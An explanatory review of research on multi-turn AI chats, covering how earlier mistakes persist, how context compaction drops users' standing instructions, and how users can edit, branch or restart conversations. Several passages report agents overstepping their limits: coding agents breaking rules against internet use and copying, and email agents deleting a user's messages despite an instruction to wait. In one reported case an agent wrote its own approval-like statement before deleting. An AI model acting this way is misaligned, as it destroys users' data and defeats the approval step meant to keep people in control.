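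Outdated text can cause problems even if it was correct when written. UMAP and t-SNE are ways to plot complex data as points on a flat chart. A user asked for a UMAP plot, and GPT-5.2 chose the Jaccard setting, which measures how much two sets of yes-or-no answers differ. When the user later wrote "Use TSNE instead", GPT-5.2 rewrote the code for t-SNE but kept the Jaccard setting. When the UMAP code was not in the context, GPT-5.2 left that setting out.

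Huang and colleagues count the carried-over setting as a bug because, they say, it is incompatible with the t-SNE software. This example is less clear-cut than the Vico one, because Jaccard suits yes-or-no data whichever method draws the chart. If the software did accept Jaccard, keeping it would be sensible.

To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 label 729 of GPT-5.2's replies in 150 conversations. It found context pollution in 104 replies (14%) across 59 conversations (39%). In 39 cases, the most common type, GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier task or style despite a new instruction. Another 30 cases involved incorrect code, and 27 involved a false fact from an earlier reply.

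The researchers then tested whether the content of the old replies caused the problems or only their length. They replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 cases of the three main types disappeared. This supports the content explanation, but less strongly than it appears to. The unrelated text came from Wikipedia or, for the coding cases, from random pieces of Python code, so it was very unlikely to contain the same mistakes for GPT-5.2 to copy. Some of the problems might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

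### Tasks revealed one piece at a time

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete tasks, such as writing a program, querying a database or solving a word problem, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece asks only how long until he is ready for a snowball fight, and the others supply the details.

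A model playing the user revealed at most one piece of the problem per turn. If the assistant has only been told that the goal is 60 snowballs and that 20 can be made in an hour, it might answer three hours (60 ÷ 20). When the simulated user then reveals that 8 snowballs melt every hour, the assistant has to change its answer to five hours (60 ÷ 12).

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, ten times on each task. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received a task in pieces over several turns than when they received it whole. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting and rewording the tasks wasn't the main cause of the drop.

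A figure caption in the same paper gives the drop as 35% but doesn't explain how the researchers calculated it. 39% is the better number to use because the detailed results support it. Across the 15 models, the average score over several turns was 61% of the score when the models were given the complete task. The 39% is a relative drop. Averaging all the reported scores gives a fall from about 67 to 40 out of 100, or 27 points.

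The researchers separated two possible reasons for a lower average, lower aptitude and higher unreliability. They defined aptitude as a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) and unreliability as the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th percentile minus the 10th). Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts at ten tasks. If it always solves the same six and never the other four, it lacks the ability to do those four. If it solves nine of them in about two-thirds of its attempts, it has the ability to do those nine but uses it unreliably.

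The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. When a model was given the same task in the same pieces, its best and worst runs differed by about 50 points. One good answer in a long conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model would handle a similar conversation well.

### The influence of earlier attempts

Another test comes closer to showing that old text does harm. The simulated user revealed the pieces one by one, then repeated them all in a final message. These are the average scores on four kinds of task.

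| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| The pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The pieces over several turns, then all of them again | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the first and third rows, the last message contained everything the model needed. The main difference was that in the third row a conversation came before that message, and scores were 18 and 14 points lower. Restating everything helped, but it didn't cancel the effect of the earlier conversation.

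Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to models answering too early and then relying on those answers. In programming and mathematics, models scored 31 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. They also tended to build on old attempts instead of starting over. Even their correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete task description.

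In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to calculate how much John earns from the planks he cuts from an 80-foot tree. When it was given the tree's height, it assumed that the trunk was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume. It kept using volumes in the following turns. The invented diameter should have cancelled out, but arithmetic errors remained, and the model answered $97.80 instead of $96. A user could have noticed the made-up diameter and objected to it four turns before the final answer.

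But neither kind of problem quite matches a user's correction. The simulated user added information but never said that an answer was wrong. A clear objection might be more likely to make a model drop its old answer, or the model might apologize and patch the old answer anyway, as GPT-5.2 did with the Vico code.

### Newer models

The 15 models are now out of date, but Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. Performance again fell in many cases when the models received a task in pieces, but the size of the drop depended on the model and the task. The models that did best on complete tasks didn't necessarily do best when a task was spread over several turns.

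The researchers then replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". This raised scores by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when they repeated it to match the length of the original reply, so the shorter context doesn't explain the gain. These are net effects, since removing a reply also removes any useful work it contained.

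Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the complete task. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of the conversations, but most replacements made no difference. Because they tried about six replies per conversation, some improvements could be due to chance. The results still suggest that a few replies cause most of the harm, and that deleting everything would remove more than necessary.

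Other recent studies found similar declines without isolating their cause. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a drop on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model could search for documents. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests models that use other software, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn. Follow-up questions may be harder, so these last two results can't show how much of the decline comes from earlier mistakes.

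### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Past errors can also make a model more error-prone in general, even when it doesn't repeat them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

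The researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves, so they could choose how many of the totals were wrong. They judged each new step by whether it added correctly to the previous total, so an old mistake couldn't by itself make a new step wrong. For example, if the correct total was 40 but the history showed 45, and the next word was worth 10, then 55 counted as correct.

Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how models learn to predict text. A model tends to continue the pattern of worked examples in its context, which helps when the examples are right but makes more mistakes likely when they are full of errors.

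Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. For models that didn't reason first, removing old turns helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning helped less in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the other models. This may be because they needed the earlier turns to find out what the user wanted, so they couldn't disregard them. Real corrections are usually more like this, because the model has to use the user's request while ignoring its own bad answer.

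### Real conversations with shorter histories

If old replies can do harm, an application could leave some of them out. Huang and colleagues tested this in a paper that first appeared in February 2026 and was later revised. They took 350 real conversations from two public collections and had GPT-5.2 and three smaller models answer the users' messages again, with either the full history or a reduced version. GPT-5 then compared the answers for quality and how well they stayed on topic.

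The table shows for how many of the four models each reduced history did about as well as the full one, or better.

| What the model received with the new message | Staying on topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 4 | 3 |
| Only the previous message and reply | 4 | 3 |
| Only the user's earlier messages | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

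Summaries worked best and often beat the full text. The answers were also about a quarter shorter, because the models spent less time going over old material. But "about as well" is a generous standard, because it includes cases where the full history was better, as long as the gap between the two margins of error was no more than 10 percentage points.

Deleting the entire conversation history did clear harm, but many messages didn't depend on it. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as self-contained, meaning that a model could answer them without seeing the earlier conversation. For example, if someone asks for the plot of an imaginary Christopher Nolan film and then for a Wes Anderson one, the assistant can write the second without seeing the first.

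Corrections depend more on the conversation history than the average message does. One user asked for references, then wrote "The second one is not working" and later "This reference is also not good." Without the list of references, a model can't identify which ones the user means. An average over all messages therefore understates how much the history matters when a user is trying to fix an error.

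### A model as the judge

These results depend largely on GPT-5's judgment. To check it, one of the researchers judged 80 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 of them. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and the researcher had a stake in the study. Fluent wrong answers can also fool people and models, and most of these conversations had no answer key.

Two other common worries about AI judges matter less here. GPT-5 might favour the style of a related model such as GPT-5.2, but both answers in each comparison came from the same model. A long history might also distract the judge, so the researchers repeated the comparison showing GPT-5 only the user's messages. Answers written without the assistant's earlier replies often did about as well as answers written with them.

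The strongest support comes from a test scored against known answers rather than by GPT-5. On 103 word problems revealed in pieces, accuracy partly recovered when the models no longer saw their own replies. But these were the artificial conversations from the earlier experiment, in which the simulated user always held back details at first and models often answered too soon. The real conversations are more typical of everyday use but harder to score.

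### What should stay in the context?

Someone auditing a conversation needs all of it. Without the original mistake, a user can't tell which later statements relied on it, and a colleague can't see why the user objected. The model, however, may do better without the mistake. An application can display the full transcript and send the model a shorter version, but then the user can no longer assume that the model has received everything on the screen. Marking the messages that weren't sent would partly solve this problem.

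Choosing what to leave out is also difficult. Each of the reduced histories would treat the Louvre correction differently:

- If the model receives only the previous message and reply, it loses the correction as soon as the conversation moves on.
- If it receives a separate summary of each reply, one summary may still say that the Louvre closes on Mondays.
- If it receives only the user's messages, the mistake disappears and "The website says it closes on Tuesdays" remains, although "it" makes sense only if an earlier message named the museum.

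Summaries can also drop instructions the user still wants the assistant to follow.

Huang and colleagues trained a program to decide, turn by turn, whether to show GPT-5.2 its old replies. The program kept over 99% of the full history's performance but still used 87% of the text, and it wasn't very good at predicting which version GPT-5 would prefer. It also had to keep or remove all the old replies together, so it couldn't remove one bad reply and keep the rest.

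A user who can't control the filter can still write corrections that make sense by themselves. "The Louvre closes on Tuesdays, so plan my visit for Monday" gives the fact and the resulting change, while "No, the other day" depends on a reply the model may no longer receive. A self-contained correction also leaves the model less to infer when the old replies remain, though in the experiment with GPT-4o, a full restatement only partly made up for earlier wrong attempts. Starting a new chat with the corrected facts would remove those attempts, but it would also lose anything useful the user forgot to copy.

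## Why do assistants forget instructions that are still on the screen?

An assistant can stop following instructions the user still relies on, even though mistakes the user has corrected can continue to influence it. This matters most for side constraints, which are a user's standing instructions on how to carry out a task. Suppose the tourist starts by writing "Don't book anything until I confirm the dates." Sixty turns later, the assistant buys Louvre tickets for Monday, even though the instruction is still in the conversation.

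Two different failures look the same in the transcript. The model may have received the instruction and failed to follow it, or the application may have left it out of the context, usually because a summary had replaced the older messages.

### Instructions that are in the context

In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that models used information in the middle of a long text less well than information at its beginning or end. A year later, Zhao and colleagues found that models became less likely to follow a user's stated preference after only a few turns about something else. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies and provides newer figures.

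In each test conversation, the user's first message included an instruction, for example to show any email to the user before sending it. About 100,000 tokens later, the user made a request that the instruction covered, such as "Email Sarah and let her know I'll be late." The model then chose between a response that followed the instruction and one that broke it, so random choices would have followed it half the time. The table gives the share of choices that followed the instruction in conversations where the assistant had been using tools.

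| Model | No instruction | Instruction at the start of the full conversation | Instruction after a short summary, just before the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1% | 65.1% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.5% | 45.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37.9% | 39.3% | 99.4% |

An instruction at the start of the conversation made almost no difference for Qwen3 and Gemma, but all three models followed it nearly every time when it came just before the request. In the last column, though, the instruction was closer and the context was also much shorter, so the figures don't show which change mattered more.

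All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they are weaker than the models behind the main chat assistants. But stronger models also break rules that are in their context. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had coding agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. The rules prohibited using the internet, copying the original program, and submitting work derived from it. On two tasks, an AI judge found 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule. In 10 of them, it did so before any summary had replaced the rules, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. The conversation was still fairly short then, so its length probably doesn't explain the violations.

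### How compaction works

The other cause is compaction. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex do it:

1. The application counts the tokens in the context and compares the total with a threshold somewhat below the context window.
2. When the total passes the threshold, the application sends the conversation to a model and asks for a summary.
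3. The summary replaces the conversation in the context. The application may keep the old messages in storage, but it stops sending them to the model.

Developers can build the same process into their own products. The sample code in OpenAI's *Compaction* sets the threshold at 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI tells developers they can drop whatever came before the latest compaction.

The summaries are very short. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, models reduced 100,000 tokens to between about 350 and 860 on average, and their summaries of 10,000 tokens were only slightly shorter. A summary of the Paris conversation might read: "The user is planning three days in Paris. They have chosen a hotel and will visit the Louvre on Monday. The next step is tickets." This invented summary contains what the assistant needs to continue but leaves out the instruction to wait.

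The next compaction starts from this summary and the messages added since. If one summary omits an instruction, later summaries can't include it unless a newer message repeats it. Summarizing the full stored history every time would avoid this, but it would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5, a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

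### What chat products tell their users

Claude's chat application summarizes earlier messages in long conversations for users on paid plans who have turned on code execution, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. Users may see a notice that Claude is "organizing its thoughts". Anthropic says it keeps the full chat history so that Claude can refer to it. The model could look up an old instruction there, but if the summary doesn't mention the instruction, nothing may prompt the model to search for it.

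Many Claude conversations will never get that far, because several current models have a window of 1 million tokens in the chat application. That is roughly 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's figure of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. Users can instead get an error when a message exceeds the chat's length limit, which is inconvenient but lets them know that the conversation no longer fits.

ChatGPT's windows can be much smaller. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI lists 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for Plus and 128,000 for Pro. At the same rate, the free window holds about 40 pages. In a longer chat, a free user can still scroll to the first message, but the model can't receive the whole conversation at once. Digital Today, drawing on a TechRadar article, reports that ChatGPT users can't accurately check how much of the window is left.

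Android Authority reported an X user's claim that the Gemini app forgets earlier instructions after 25 to 30 messages, even though its advertised context window is much larger. The user attributed this to a hidden limit of about 16,000 tokens. But the forgetting alone doesn't establish the cause, because a model can also fail to follow an instruction it has received.

Some smaller products and programming tools are more open about compaction. Dartmouth College's chat service lets users switch compaction on or off, choose the threshold, and view and edit the result, according to Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction*. TypingMind, a chat product that works with various models, can mark the point where it summarized the conversation and let users read the summary, but its team version hides this marker by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a live indicator of how full the context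 is. After a compaction, Codex displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue wrote on X that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. A Business Insider headline that day called her Meta AI's alignment director and quoted her as saying "I had to RUN to my Mac mini". Wang and colleagues, who cite both accounts, write that the agent reportedly began deleting emails after her large inbox triggered compaction.

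Yue's experience alone can't show that compaction was responsible, so the experiment Wang and colleagues modelled on it is more informative. They gave a gpt-oss-120b agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which ones to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a tool that could delete emails without a separate approval step. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using the same summary instructions as OpenClaw. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, but never approved a deletion.

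The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted some in 30 of 100 sessions afterward. In one of these sessions, the summary left out the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

The 100 sessions came from only 20 different conversations, each continued with five different phrases. The experiment also had no group that continued beyond 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some deletions might have happened anyway as the agent got further into the task. But comparing the sessions suggests that losing the instruction contributed to the deletions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing from the summary (37%), compared with 2 of the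 25 where it was still there (8%).

Repeating the instruction didn't always work, even though the model had certainly received it. In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote a statement that sounded like approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How many instructions survive?

Wang and colleagues also tested compaction on a larger scale. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Reply in bullet points only, no paragraphs", and inserted each one into 150 long conversations, 50 of each of three kinds. On average, the summary still contained the instruction in 17% of cases.

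That average covers eight compaction methods, and their results differed widely. Two of them, one that kept only the last five turns and one that deleted less informative words, almost never preserved the instruction. The table shows four of the others.

| Model and summary instructions | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, general | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
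| GPT-5.4 mini, general | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4 mini kept an average of 50% across its six results, compared with 6% for the open-weight models and simpler methods combined. It was the only proprietary model in the comparison, and Wang and colleagues tested it on longer conversations and fewer examples because of the cost. So the 17% isn't a good estimate for the strongest current assistants.

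The chat results also come from unusual conversations. To reach 100,000 tokens, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate ChatGPT conversations on related topics. The tool-use conversations combined about seven recordings each, while the 100,000-token research conversations were complete recordings. A model summarizing 128 short chats could wrongly assume that an instruction in the first one no longer applied. That would still be an error here, because the instructions began with "For the rest of this session".

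Wang and colleagues also looked at 126 instructions that people had written in descriptions of software problems that coding agents then worked on. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. Even so, after compaction the model chose the response that followed the instruction in at least 80% of cases. Many of these instructions may have asked for what the model would have done anyway.

### Measuring the effect on behaviour

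A summary can contain an instruction that the model ignores, or omit one that it happens to follow. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated effective retention, which is how much of an instruction's possible effect on behaviour remains after compaction:

effective retention = (compacted − no constraint) / (upper bound − no constraint)

Each term is the share of choices that followed the instruction. "Compacted" is the share after compaction, "no constraint" is the share in the full conversation without the instruction, and "upper bound" is the share when the instruction comes straight after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with general summary instructions in the tool-use conversations, these were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%:

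(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 ≈ 0.238

About 24% of the possible effect therefore remained. The same calculation for the full conversation, in which 65.1% of choices followed the instruction, gives only 36%. In this test, the instruction had already lost most of its effect before compaction removed anything. Small differences on this scale mean little, because the method that deleted less informative words had an effective retention of 7.5% even though it kept none of the instructions in these conversations.

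Compaction reduced instruction-following more when the model could write its own reply or use tools than when it chose between two options. Wang and colleagues tested six of the instructions in this more open format. The model followed them 73% of the time with the full conversation and 32% after compaction, compared with 28% when it had never received them. These percentages exclude replies that the AI judge couldn't classify. The relative importance of the two causes therefore depends on the test, and users are more likely to encounter the open format.

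### Instructions in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in recordings of people working with Claude Code. They took 44 sessions that included a compaction and used a model to extract 269 instructions that still applied at that point. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second model.

In practice, people's instructions are often part of the work itself, which may explain much of the difference from the 17% in the earlier experiment. More than a third specified features of the software, and the summaries dropped only 6% of those. But they dropped 36% of instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues likewise found that instructions on how to reach an answer survived least often on average. The categories in the real sessions are small (39 instructions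 concerned how to work), but the second model's results also showed much higher losses in these two categories than among features.

Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to continue. They also point out that an agent can often reread its files to recover details of what it is building, but an instruction such as "pause for my review" may exist only in the conversation. In an ordinary chat without files, everything the user has asked for could exist only there.

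Repeated compaction seems to make the losses worse. When agents rebuilt programs from scratch, they omitted an average of 0.9 of the three rules from their first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although they had been explicitly instructed to include constraints that should persist. Part of the increase may reflect the mix of models, because those that compacted most often also dropped the most rules. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

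It is less clear how often a lost instruction leads to a violation. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). When they rebuilt programs, they broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a kept one in 0.3%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The inbox experiment showed a much larger gap, perhaps because the agent was already looking for emails to delete. An agent that loses the instruction "don't touch the login page" does no harm if it never has a reason to change that page.

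### What a user can do

The most direct evidence for restating an instruction comes from the inbox experiment, where a reminder cut the share of sessions with deletions from 30% to 13%. The agent got the reminder only once and could then work through up to about 100,000 more tokens. In the tests with a single request, models followed the instruction at least 93% of the time when it came straight after a summary. The tourist would therefore do better to write "Find Louvre tickets for Monday, but don't buy them until I confirm" than to rely on a message from sixty turns earlier. The instruction would then be in the latest message, so restating it should help whether the old one was missing from the context or the model had failed to follow it.

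Restating an instruction shortly before compaction also makes the summary more likely to include it. When gpt-oss-120b wrote summaries of tool-use conversations that included a section for constraints, it kept 36% of instructions from the user's first message, 57% from the middle of the conversation and 80% from the user's latest message. But the user has to know when compaction is coming, which is easier in Claude Code than in an ordinary chat.

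Clear wording helps less. Starting an instruction with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22% with the general summary instructions and from 24% to 38% with the section for constraints. Adding "For the rest of this session" made little further difference. Repeating an instruction in several messages also helped, but the benefit levelled off by about 30 repetitions.

Developers can preserve many more instructions by storing them in a separate list. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, add any standing instruction to a list, and attach the list to the summary after compaction. The list captured 90% to 95% of the inserted instructions, and the assistant then followed 93% to 96% of them. Only asking the summarizing model to preserve every constraint raised retention in the chat conversations to 25% or 38%, depending on the model.

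The separate list has been tested only on the 15 instructions the researchers wrote, most of them easy to recognize as standing instructions. The published description of the method covers adding instructions and avoiding duplicates, but not removing instructions the user has withdrawn. If the tourist later confirmed the dates, "Don't book anything" could remain on the list.

Users can keep a similar list themselves and paste it in before an important request. Claude users can also put key guidelines in a project's instructions or, in Claude Code, in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic says remains available after the user clears the conversation. Neither of these studies measured how well user-maintained lists work. If a product displays its summary, as Dartmouth's does, users can check it for important instructions and add any that are missing.

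It is safer to limit what the assistant can do when its actions would be hard to undo. A tourist who hasn't given the assistant a way to pay doesn't need it to remember "Don't book anything". The agent in the inbox experiment could have suggested emails to delete without having a tool to delete them.

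## Is it better to edit the history, branch it or start again?

A user can correct an old mistake by sending a new message, or can remove the mistake from what the model receives. Chat products offer several ways to remove it, which differ in what the model receives next and what the user can still look up afterward.

This example adapts a task that Barry and Hines gave study participants. A user wants to know Iceland's gross domestic product (GDP) for 2022, the value of everything the country produced that year. They first ask what GDP measures. They then type "What was Iceland's GDP in 2021?" by mistake, and then ask "What are the largest categories?" The assistant answers all three questions, the last two for the wrong year. The conversation is six messages long when the user notices the error.

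| Method | What the user does | What the model receives next | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message | Writes "Sorry, I meant 2022" | All six messages and the correction | Everything, in order |
| Regenerating | Asks for another version of the last reply | The first five messages, including the question about 2021 | Both versions of the reply, if the product keeps them |
| Editing | Changes 2021 to 2022 in the third message | The first two messages and the corrected question | The new conversation, and the old one if the product keeps it |
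| Branching | Opens a new chat from the first reply and asks about 2022 | The first two messages and the new question | The complete old chat and the new one |
| Starting again | Opens an empty chat and asks for Iceland's GDP in 2022 and its largest categories | Only the new request | Two unconnected chats |

The application may also add a system prompt and memory in every case, so even an empty chat could bring 2021 back.

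Correcting a mistake in a follow-up message is quick and keeps the fullest record. If a user asks about 2021 and then writes "Sorry, I meant 2022", anyone who reads the chat later can see the wrong year, the answers that relied on it and the correction. But the message doesn't make clear whether the assistant should redo the total, the categories or both. The 2021 figures also stay in the context, and the assistant could use them by mistake in a later answer.

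Regenerating the reply doesn't help here, because the wrong year is in the user's message and every new version will answer the same question. It is more useful when the error arose in the reply. If the user had asked about the right year and got a doubtful figure, a second version might give a different one, which would mean at least one was wrong. A user who keeps only the version they prefer loses this evidence of an error.

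Editing removes the wrong year and the answers that depended on it, along with everything else that came later. The user has to ask about the categories again, which is easy with one question but not with twenty, especially if most had nothing to do with the year.

In this example, branching gives the model the same text as editing and leaves the old chat unchanged. But the user has to branch from a reply that came before the mistake. A branch from the second reply would copy the question about 2021 into the new chat. ChatGPT creates branches from its own replies, so a user who made the mistake in the first message can't branch from before it.

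Starting again removes all the old text, but the user has to remember what was worth keeping, such as an earlier request for figures in US dollars. The main evidence for starting again is the experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which GPT-4o did better with a complete task at the start of a chat than with the same details restated at the end of one.

Editing is the best way to fix a single wrong year, if the product allows it, because the user changes one digit and repeats one question. A new chat makes more sense when the mistakes are scattered over many messages. A follow-up message is enough when little depends on the error, and is preferable when someone else will need to see the correction.

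### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini allow

In a September 2026 study, Barry and Hines report that Gemini lets users edit only their most recent message, while ChatGPT and Claude let them edit any of their messages. An edit in ChatGPT or Claude starts a new path from that point and leaves the old one unchanged. A Gemini user in the GDP example could change the last question to "What were the largest categories in 2022?", but the question and answer about 2021 would remain above it.

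ChatGPT restricted editing more for part of 2026. By the end of April, users were complaining in the OpenAI forum thread *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT* that they could edit only their last message. One reported that OpenAI had made the change so conversations would load faster. Another, who used ChatGPT to invent fictional worlds, had started a branch for every change, and their chat list was "filled to the brim". Several said they would switch to Claude, which still let users edit earlier messages.

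According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, users can edit any of their messages and retry any reply, which matches Barry and Hines's description. OpenAI's release notes from March to October 2026 mention neither the limit nor its removal.

Branching is newer. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade* quotes OpenAI's announcement of September 4, 2025, that branching was available to logged-in users on the web. Branching creates a new chat containing the entire conversation up to the chosen reply, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature*.

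Attachments can complicate an edit. ChatGPT's iPhone app has let users edit messages with attachments since June 2026. In Opal, an assistant from the software company Optimizely, an edit carries over only the text, according to *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat*. If a user corrects the year in a question about an attached spreadsheet, the model might then answer without the spreadsheet.

### Rewriting the whole conversation

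Editing a message normally discards the ones after it. Barry and Hines built a prototype that rewrites them instead. The user switches to an "Edit History" mode and types a request, such as to change the year in the GDP question and update the later answers. The application sends this request and the whole transcript to Gemini 2.5, which writes a new transcript, and the application displays that one in place of the old. In their notation,

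*T*′ = *f*(*T*, *e*)

where *T* is the old transcript, *e* is the request and *T*′ is the new transcript. In the GDP example there would still be six messages, but the third would ask about 2022 and the fourth and sixth would contain new figures.

Before trying the prototype, 17 people reported how they usually corrected a chatbot, and could give more than one answer. Of these, 16 sent a follow-up message, 12 copied an old prompt, changed it and sent it again, 6 edited the old message, and 4 started a new chat. Gemini was among the chatbots that 16 of the 17 knew best or used most, so Gemini's limit on editing may partly explain why so few of them edited.

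Participants then corrected a mistake, added a constraint and removed an unwanted topic, each once with follow-up messages and once with the rewriting mode. They preferred rewriting on all five ratings: how free the conversation was of outdated information, how clear its current assumptions were, how confident they felt that the chatbot would follow those assumptions, how likely they were to start again, and how easy the correction was.

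These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't measure whether the rewritten answers were accurate. Fifteen of the 17 participants were technology professionals. The first rating also favours rewriting almost by definition, because the feature is designed to remove outdated information. The statistical tests treated each person's ratings on three tasks as separate results, which makes the findings look more certain than 17 participants can justify. More importantly for users, the study compared rewriting only with follow-ups, so it can't show whether rewriting is better than the editing that ChatGPT and Claude already offer.

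Barry and Hines also report that rewriting reduced the average length of conversations from 581 tokens to 238. These averages come from three illustrative pairs of conversations, one for each kind of change. They don't include the tokens used for the rewriting, and the prototype regenerates the entire transcript after every request.

Rewriting can also introduce new errors. The model might misunderstand the request or change a message that was already right, and some participants noticed that useful information could disappear. Someone who edits a single message knows exactly what changed, but after a rewrite they would have to check every message.

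### Finding the exchange that went wrong

A user who knows only that the result is wrong can't tell which message to edit. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method that estimates where a conversation went wrong. It treats each exchange as an update to the assistant's understanding of what the user wants. Each update rules out some possibilities, and a mistaken update can rule out the right answer. Every later proposal will then fail, however well the assistant handles the rest of the conversation.

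Suppose the user wants a table of Iceland's annual GDP for 2022, adjusted for inflation. The assistant gets everything right except the year, which it thinks is 2021. It offers the only table of annual, inflation-adjusted figures for 2021, and the user rejects it. The four remaining tables are all adjusted for inflation.

Loci calculates how well each remaining table fits the conversation. If each update has a 90% chance of being right, a simple version multiplies by 0.9 for every update a table fits and by 0.1 for every update it contradicts. Dividing each table's result by the sum of all the results gives the shares in the last column.

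| Remaining table | Updates it contradicts | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, annual | Year | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| 2023, annual | Year | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| 2021, quarterly | Annual figures | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| 2022, quarterly | Year and annual figures | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 4% |

An update's score is the sum of the shares of all the tables it rules out. The year therefore scores 68% (32 + 32 + 4), the annual figures 36% (32 + 4) and the adjustment for inflation 0%. The scores can add up to more than 100% because several updates may be wrong at once.

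Loci then acts on the highest score. If the score is low, the assistant carries on with what it has. If it is in the middle, the assistant asks the user to confirm that detail. If it is high, the assistant drops the detail without asking.

Morosini and colleagues first tested this on a version of Twenty Questions, in which the assistant identifies a hidden object from yes-or-no answers. They planted errors in the updates so that they knew where each game had gone wrong. At the highest error rate, when each update had a 50% chance of being wrong, the update Loci ranked most likely to be wrong was in fact wrong in 74.4% of the failed games. A simpler method that assumes a single error was right in 62.8%. When errors were rare, the two methods did about equally well.

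In a second test, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked its own questions and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer turns than the best alternative to reach the right answer, depending on the subject of the game. The same model also played the user, so the test doesn't show how much time real people would save.

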